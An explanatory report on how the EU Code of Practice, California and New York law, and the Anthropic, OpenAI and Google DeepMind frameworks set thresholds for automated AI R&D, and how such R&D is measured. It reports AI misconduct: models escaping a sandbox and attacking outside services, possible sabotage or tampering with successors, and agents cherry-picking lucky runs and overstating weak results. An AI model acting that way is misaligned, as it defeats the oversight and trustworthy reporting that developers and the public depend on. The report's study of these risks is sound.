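# Automated AI research and development in frontier AI law: how the EU Code of Practice, California and New York treat it

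## What automated AI research is, and how a law makes a developer set thresholds

Automated AI research and development (automated AI R&D) is the use of AI models to do AI research and engineering with little or no human work. The term covers both speeding up research and taking it over. The work includes everything that goes into making a better model, such as gathering data, writing and debugging training code, designing and running experiments, and choosing what to try next. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind track how much of this work their models can do and treat high levels of it as a danger sign. The first laws on frontier models, the most advanced AI models, also make developers set danger thresholds. But those laws start from lists of harms, such as biological attacks, and skill at AI research is not in itself a harm. How far the EU, California and New York rules still cover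 automated AI R&D depends on their wording.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems improve their successors, which then improve the next ones, with less and less human involvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity "could design even better machines", leading to an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, links current discussion of the loop to Good's passage and treats the idea as speculative.

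People use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses, so they may disagree about whether it has begun even when they agree on the facts. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve it for AI that does the improving with full autonomy. The looser kind began years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in the article that researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Full autonomy has not been achieved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and says "we are not there yet".

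### From assistant to closed loop

Automation is easier to describe in stages, and in the earliest stage AI is an assistant. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of people from frontier companies, government, universities and civil society. It divides AI R&D roughly between research engineers, who write code, monitor experiments and fix bugs, and research scientists, who form hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide where to spend computing power. An assistant takes over parts of the engineer's job that a person chooses and checks. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Another participant had used internal tools to generate around a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have built himself.

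At the next stage, AI does most of the work, while people choose the problem, set the measure of success and judge the results. Leading developers had reached this stage for at least part of their research by autumn 2026. An OpenAI employee told Scribner that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction (*The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, 2026). Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of its model R&D under human supervision. In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment to test them and shared findings with one another.

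In the last stage, the closed loop, AI systems also choose the research direction, then build and train a successor that does the same. People would only check the output of what Anthropic calls a "virtual lab". The pace of progress would depend on the supply of computing power and how quickly the systems found more efficient methods.

Whether heavy automation leads to a closed loop is disputed, and Toner and colleagues describe four ways it could go. In an "explosion", each gain in automation speeds up the next, bottlenecks are overcome, and the productivity boost climbs from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then a thousandfold. In a "fizzle", automation keeps rising, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the acceleration, and capabilities level off early. In a third scenario, based on Amdahl's law from computer science, AI speeds up only some steps of research, and the slow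 steps limit the overall pace. In an "expanding pie", progress keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that only people can make, so people stay central even if research moves very fast.

The workshop participants did not agree on which of these is right, and they doubted that data would settle it soon. Each camp can fit the same evidence to its own view. If a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic sees a lack of general intelligence, while a believer blames poor software tools that someone will soon fix. If AI takes over more and more tasks, a believer expects the trend to continue, while a sceptic suspects that those tasks were the easiest to specify and grade. Toner and colleagues add that evidence about the hardest tasks, such as setting a research strategy, may not appear until shortly before full automation. A threshold placed at the closed loop could therefore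 give very little warning.

### Four routes to harm

The most direct risk is that a developer that automates its research may produce dangerous capabilities faster than anyone can build defences or check the work. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress), uses the example of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that marked a large jump in hacking ability. In the report's most worrying scenarios, jumps of that size come every week or every day, while countermeasures to threats such as an engineered virus still take as long to develop as they do now. Oversight would also become harder, because AI systems would produce fewer results that a person can follow and competition would leave less time to read them. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

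A model could also tamper with its successors. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not want, and a misaligned system could pass those goals on if it were in charge of training the next model. Several participants in the workshop stressed this danger, though Toner and colleagues label it more speculative than the loss of oversight. Anthropic describes a version that requires no deliberate tampering, in which the rare misbehaviour of present models compounds from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control. The existing evidence concerns whether developers can contain their models and has little bearing on whether models would pass on misaligned goals. The IFP paper cites an incident of July 2026 in which several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment,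 took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. The incident is a reason to doubt that a developer would catch tampering, but it does not show that a model would attempt it.

A model that can do AI research could also be stolen or copied. The numbers that make up a trained model, its weights, fit on ordinary storage, and whoever steals them has the model. The thief could then use it for AI research and need not keep any of the original developer's safeguards. A competitor can also copy part of a model's ability by training another model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. The IFP paper does not list theft or copying among its main risks, but it recommends government action against both weight theft and hostile distillation. The need for computing power limits the danger somewhat. Toner and colleagues expect access to computing power to determine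 how much an organisation gains from automated research, so stolen weights would be most useful to a state or company that already owns large data centres.

There is also a risk if only one developer has the ability. Its internal models could improve so quickly that they far surpass the models available to everyone else, giving it economic power or an advantage in cyber operations or persuasion. The IFP paper calls this speculative but points to the long record of companies that sought and abused such imbalances. Tight security around the model weights protects the public from the consequences of theft, but it also protects the developer's lead.

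All four routes depend to some degree on whether skill at AI research carries over to other kinds of work. Some workshop participants found it obvious that a system able to automate AI R&D would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need costly new data for each field, or slow trial and error in laboratories and factories, which would mean a delay between upheaval inside AI companies and effects outside them. Toner and colleagues note that such a delay could give governments time to respond. The IFP paper judges the risks plausible if automation does speed up progress, but hard to evaluate on present evidence. That seems fair, though it makes the case for concern weaker than the one for biological weapons, where the harm has precedents.

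### What sets this capability apart

Most of the capabilities that developers test for could be used directly to cause harm. For example, a novice could follow a model's guidance to make a nerve agent. Automated AI R&D creates risk less directly, because better research produces models that are better at hacking, biology and persuasion. An assessor therefore has to reason about models that do not exist yet.

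Developers are also trying to automate AI research. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and IFP reports that leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated full automation by that year. Training a model to refuse therefore makes less sense as a safeguard here than it does for nerve agents, where refusing questions loses a developer almost no business. A developer that trained its model to refuse AI research would be abandoning its own plan. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even those that dislike the consequences. The companies' commercial interest is also a reason to be cautious about their forecasts. Salvaggio describes the intelligence explosion as one of the promises of the AI boom, and notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4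 trillion.

Developers also use the capability mostly inside the company, whereas product regulation usually applies once a company sells something. Researchers at frontier companies often start working with a new model before its release, and a company that gains an advantage from its best model may wait longer to release it. Toner and colleagues warn of a scenario in which enormous acceleration happens in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company.

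### From a named harm to a safeguard

The European Union, California and New York take much the same approach to frontier AI, which one can call a framework mandate. The lawmaker names the harms that matter, and the developer writes a safety framework, a document that states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The developer also defines capability thresholds in the framework, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. It then tests its models against those thresholds and applies the safeguards it has described.

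When a law lists biological weapons as a risk, for example, a developer might set its threshold at the point where a model gives someone with basic scientific training substantial help in producing a known pathogen. To test a new model against that threshold, the developer could ask it expert questions, hire specialists to try to extract dangerous instructions, or compare how far volunteers get with and without it. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds filters, restricts access and protects the weights more closely, or it holds the model back.

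The lawmaker decides what the thresholds must cover and leaves the developer to set their level. CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre, stresses that under the EU Code of Practice developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance and in measurable terms, so they cannot loosen the standard as a launch date approaches. CSET considers this a real advance because almost no company had previously defined acceptable risk.

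If a law does not name automated AI R&D, no developer has to set a threshold for it as such. The duty can arise only indirectly, when the capability bears on a harm that the law does name. The EU Code of Practice lists four risks that every developer in the scheme must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other large-scale risks from their own models. California and New York define catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, injuries and property damage. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) summarises New York's definition, which resembles California's, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to at least $1 billion in damage. The harm must result from the model helping with CBRN weapons, committing serious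 crimes without meaningful human intervention, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

### The four instruments

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, apply to those with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. A model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of such models have had to assess and reduce those risks since August 2, 2025. They must also notify the European Commission while a model is still in development if they know it will qualify. For models on the market before that date, Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives a deadline of August 2, 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. According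 to the European Commission (2026), its AI Office can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, order a model off the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, although it prefers to start with technical talks.

The Act is vague about what assessing and reducing risk involves, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") contains the four-item list of risks and the duty to write a framework. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signatories have a simpler way to do so. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI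 signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and neither it nor the Chinese developer DeepSeek is on the list.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk and to follow it. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU cutoff, and has annual revenue above $500 million. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

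New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, after amendments brought it close to California's law. Both laws use the same two size tests and impose the same framework duty, but Davis Polk notes a few differences. New York requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the Act and can write further rules. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Both state laws face some uncertainty because a December 2025 presidential order directed federal agencies to challenge, in court if necessary, state AI laws that the administration considers excessive.

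## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their AI research thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for automated AI R&D before any law required them to have a safety framework. They measure the capability in two ways. One is what a model can do, for example whether it could do the work of a research engineer or of the whole research staff. The other is pace, an estimate of whether AI progress now runs at some multiple of its earlier rate because AI does part of the research. A developer can test one model's abilities before release, but it can estimate pace only from a series of models. Some of those models are never released, so outsiders depend heavily on the developer's own data.

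In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that the company had met its threshold for pace, a day after publishing a finding that its newest model had not. Both statements can be true because of the threshold's wording.

### Anthropic: replacing the researchers or doubling the pace

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (RSP; 2026), took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2. The RSP's threshold covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples. For now it tests only for AI R&D, because current models are probably strongest there and the company finds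 the field easier to assess. It also argues that faster AI research could by itself lead very quickly to the threats in all the other fields.

Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably results from automated AI R&D would also meet the threshold.

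For the acceleration test to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the rate of each of two baselines. One is the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and the other is the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

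Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a developer triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a baseline year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice that rate, the developer would make two such years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. A company whose researchers had become twice as productive could fall well short of doubling its rate of progress, since doubling the input to research does not necessarily double the output.

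The second baseline also makes the test harder to meet. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI, but AI has kept it at that former pace. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been otherwise, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met because the rate is no higher than before.

### What Anthropic does at the threshold

Meeting the threshold does not by itself stop development. Anthropic's plan consists mostly of security work and gathering better evidence about how its models behave. It would complete ambitious research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers. It would keep central logs of all critical AI development, which it calls "eyes on everything", and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It would systematically assess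 its models' alignment, and use adversarial tests and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to check whether its audits can be trusted. Its own testers would have to find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Anthropic would report on all of this in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, and at least one independent outside party would review them.

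Anthropic began some of this work long before it declared the threshold met. It had launched the security projects by April 2026, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed its goal for internal testers on October 6. The company built an automated system for attacking its safeguards and compared it with bug bounties it had run between April and September. That goal covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons, whereas the plan for the threshold refers to safeguards on deployed models in general.

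Besides its own plan, Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry. A developer at the threshold should make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects this to require roughly the fourth of the five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. The argument must also cover malicious insiders with the widest access, up to the chief executive. The developer must also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, or are for other reasons unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic wants very high standards of evidence for this, because AI systems may by then be doing much of the safety analysis and could manipulate it. However, Anthropic says of its recommendations, "we cannot commit to following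 them unilaterally".

Anthropic commits to a delay in only two situations, and both depend on its competitors:

- It has a model that crosses the threshold, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it could make the strong argument for safety or no longer had a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic would then match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it did.

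Neither commitment applies if several developers are close together and one of them is careless, which is also when a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it does not promise to.

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation (roughly, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help) but none for AI research. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level first set, did not call for stronger safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for AI R&D. Anthropic argued that models that significantly advanced AI development could outpace its ability to evaluate new risks, and might also give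 early warning that AI could automate research in other fields.

In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The higher level required a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. For a model at AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", an argument that identified the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them. Anthropic asked for evidence of alignment because of the kind of harm it expected. According to the changelog to its policy, the danger at this level came mainly from AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, and generally did not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

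In a note of February 10, Anthropic (2026) stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though the threshold did not require one. It had promised such reports when it launched Opus 4.5.

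Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped the entry-level threshold. Anthropic moved the concern about sabotage to a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. This threshold covers systems that a company relies on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage making a later catastrophe much more likely. At that threshold, Anthropic plans to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the remaining risk in its Risk Reports. Anthropic kept the higher of the two AI R&D levels, with new wording, as its present AI R&D threshold.

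Version 3.0 also removed the firmest consequence of crossing a threshold. Under earlier versions, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

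Anthropic weakened its commitments when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had promised to reduce its own risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, and it now promises this only under certain conditions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the rewrite, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and that it had warned from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, which makes the change less surprising.

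The definition changed twice more that year. In version 3.0 Anthropic had described the doubling as an ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress in capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April the company clarified that it meant capabilities, which is harder to achieve. In July it excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays level or slows. It reasoned that if other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, the existing trend should continue, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. Anthropic acknowledged that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

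There is a good argument for each revision, but both ruled out the interpretation that would have made the threshold easier to meet. Under the current policy, AI could do most of Anthropic's research without meeting the threshold, as long as progress did not double and the models could not replace the whole research staff. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, and the entry-level threshold was an earlier one.

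### Has Anthropic reached it?

During 2026 Anthropic became less certain that its models were below the threshold. In February it argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a less capable model causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. In April Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold either, but with less confidence than for any earlier model, according to *Overview*, an online summary of the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests). Progress had visibly sped up by then, which Anthropic attributed to advances by human researchers.

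Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still put the company below the threshold, but "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, it said, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic shared an unredacted version with METR, which disagreed in part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the figures in the unredacted version implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of a doubling. Even so, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

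Anthropic announced the change in the prospectus for its share sale, and Zinner compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In a November 2 amendment, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

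In its November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (also offered with stricter safeguards as Claude Fable 5.2), Anthropic says that it does not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model does not seem close to replacing its research staff. The two documents are consistent because the acceleration test lets Anthropic rely on what it expects as well as what it has observed. Zinner defends this feature, arguing that by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished, so a company that waits for proof will put its safeguards in place too late.

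A judgement based on forecasts is harder to check, however. In its filing, Anthropic does not identify which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts of this kind but could not publish them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers.

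Some outsiders think Anthropic did not need to appeal to the future. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's public findings with the wording of the policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she was giving a personal view and had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted report. Whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold matters more for its credibility than for the plan that now applies, because a threshold is supposed to give warning before the change it describes.

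Anthropic's obligations under the November determination are also unclear. Its policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has not named such a model, because it met the threshold through its overall pace, which is not a property of any single model. On a strict reading, the policy would not require the review until Anthropic designates one, although its plan for the threshold includes a review anyway. The commitment to delay if Anthropic is well ahead is broader, since it also covers a highly capable model that the company will "imminently develop". Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications and will publish more.

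### OpenAI: an assistant for every researcher, then full automation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for the capability OpenAI calls "AI self-improvement". A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI R&D, indicated either by an AI agent that works as a superhuman research scientist or by a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of the second indicator is the step from o1 to its successor o3, compressed into about four weeks.

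OpenAI's High threshold is probably easier to reach than Anthropic's threshold, because a good assistant for every researcher need not double the pace of progress. Critical is much harder to reach if judged by pace. Anthropic can act on a doubling it only expects, while OpenAI would need to see a fivefold acceleration that had already lasted for months. At that speed, a company would make a year's worth of 2024 progress about every ten weeks. The "superhuman research scientist" is meant to provide an earlier signal, but OpenAI does not explain how it would recognise one. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, objects that models already outperform people at some narrow tasks, so the framework needs a criterion for when an AI researcher counts as superhuman.

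At High, the specific safeguard for this capability is security, meaning stronger protection of the model against theft. OpenAI's general rule is that it will not deploy a model at a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Under the framework, OpenAI would then stop further development until it had specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The same critique points out that the company has never defined that standard. That gap could mean a long stop, since OpenAI would have to invent the safeguards first, or it could leave the company free to decide under commercial pressure which safeguards are good enough.

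The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had no separate category for self-improvement and covered AI research under "model autonomy", together with a model's ability to escape its developer's control and copy itself. In April 2025 OpenAI made self-improvement its own category and moved self-replication to a new group of "research" categories, along with hiding capabilities and evading safeguards. OpenAI studies these abilities, but they do not have thresholds that trigger safeguards. OpenAI also stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported, so High is now the first level with any consequences. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it aimed to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most.

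The revision made the threshold for AI research more precise and gave it a stated baseline, so the revision was not simply a weakening. However, OpenAI dropped the threshold for self-replication. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic adopted similar reasoning ten months later. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

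In February 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was below its High threshold for self-improvement. That judgement predates GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra and does not cover them. OpenAI also makes such judgements largely on its own. The critique of its threshold found that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator. OpenAI had brought in the nonprofit SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for biology, and three outside bodies for cyber capabilities.

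OpenAI's handling of hacking ability suggests what it might do when it is unsure whether a model has reached a Critical threshold. After tests of a model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, without waiting for proof that the model had them. A similar rule for AI research would make up for some of the vagueness in the definition of Critical, though OpenAI would still decide when doubt was serious enough.

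### Google DeepMind: acceleration and automation

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has two thresholds, or "critical capability levels", for what the company calls "machine learning R&D". A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development, making AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

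The automation level is close to Anthropic's test of replacing its staff, but slightly less demanding because it refers to any one team rather than the entire research workforce. The acceleration level is harder to compare because Google DeepMind no longer attaches a number to it. In the first version, from May 2024, the company's example was algorithmic progress at three times its previous pace. In February 2025 the example became double the 2020 to 2024 rate. The third version refers only to "historical rates". The change from three to two made the threshold stricter on the developer, since a smaller speed-up is enough to reach it. Removing the number gave the company more room for judgement, and outsiders can no longer say with much confidence when a model has reached the threshold.

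Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for model weights at the automation level than at the acceleration level. It also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low, before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. In September 2025 it extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that reach the machine learning R&D levels, on the grounds that such use can be dangerous even without a release. The company had come to see these models as a possible source of misalignment risk as well as of misuse by outsiders. The extension strengthened the framework considerably, because automated AI R&D takes place mostly inside the company.

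Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither level. It relied in part on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems on which human experts have also been scored. RE-Bench helps show whether a model could do a researcher's job, but it is much less informative about the acceleration level, which depends on how the pace of progress has changed. The finding also predates Gemini 4 Argon, so it is weak evidence about Google's current models.

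### Developers with a later threshold, or none

Under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework of February 2025, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D only if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks. The framework has no lower threshold for AI that only speeds up research, so a company following it could see a large acceleration without crossing any threshold.

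Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework in the same month and included no threshold for AI research. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the capabilities that could cause them, so its framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The California and New York laws also start from outcomes. As Meta's framework shows, a developer can follow that method in good faith and still leave out automated AI R&D, because its harms come through other capabilities.

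### The thresholds compared

The judgements on OpenAI's and Google's models in this table are older than the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models.

| Developer and version | Threshold | Baseline | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026: replacement | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers | Anthropic's own research staff, at a cost within a factor of five | Security projects, logging, alignment assessments and outside review; a delay only under conditions that depend on competitors | Not met; Mythos 5.2 not close (November 2026) |
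| Anthropic, July 2026: acceleration | AI progress at double the rate, plausibly because of automation | Both the rate expected without much AI help and the fastest sustained rate seen without it | The same measures as for replacement | Met on the basis of expected future models (November 10, 2026); Mythos 5.2 itself judged not to meet it |
| OpenAI, April 2025: High | Equivalent to a mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Stronger security; no deployment until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks | GPT-5.3-Codex below it (February 2026) |
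| OpenAI, April 2025: Critical | Superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Pace of progress in 2024 | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | GPT-5.3-Codex below it (February 2026) |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates, with no number | Stronger security; safety case before release or large-scale internal use | Gemini 3 Pro below it (November 2025) |
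| Google DeepMind, September 2025: automation | Model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI | A Google research team, at comparable cost | Still stronger security; safety case before release or large-scale internal use | Gemini 3 Pro below it (November 2025) |

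## How AI's contribution to AI research is measured

A threshold for automated AI R&D is only useful if someone can tell when a developer has crossed it. Developers and outside researchers use three kinds of measure. Task tests give a model a piece of research work and score the result. Usage figures track how much work AI does inside a company, such as the share of code it writes. Pace estimates compare how fast models improve now with how fast they improved before. These measures can easily give different results. A model may do well on tests that don't resemble most real research, and a company may use AI for nearly everything without its models improving any faster, because it lacks computing power.

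### Tests of research tasks

Most task tests set a goal that a computer can score. Anthropic runs one at every release, asking Claude to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The test is better for comparing models with each other or with a person.

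A large gain on code that is easy to improve may not carry over to code that experts have already optimized. To test this, METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. By March 2026, contestants had cut the time to about 86 seconds. From interviews with two prolific contestants, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. It then gave AI agents the same problem to find their "expenditure horizon", the budget up to which an agent achieves at least as much as a person would for the same money.

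Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR re-ran their code, because they had only selected runs that scored well by chance. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements. METR's estimated horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000, which is small compared with what people had already invested in the contest. METR concluded that agents working alone were not dramatically speeding up progress on this problem, though people working with agents might do much better.

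Much research, unlike the speedrun, has no single number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents, running on Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

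The logs show that the agents proposed hypotheses close to those of the human authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. A second attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

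Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred approach to the question. Both models are older than Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The study is good evidence that success on scored tasks does not guarantee success on open-ended ones, but weaker evidence about what the newest models can do.

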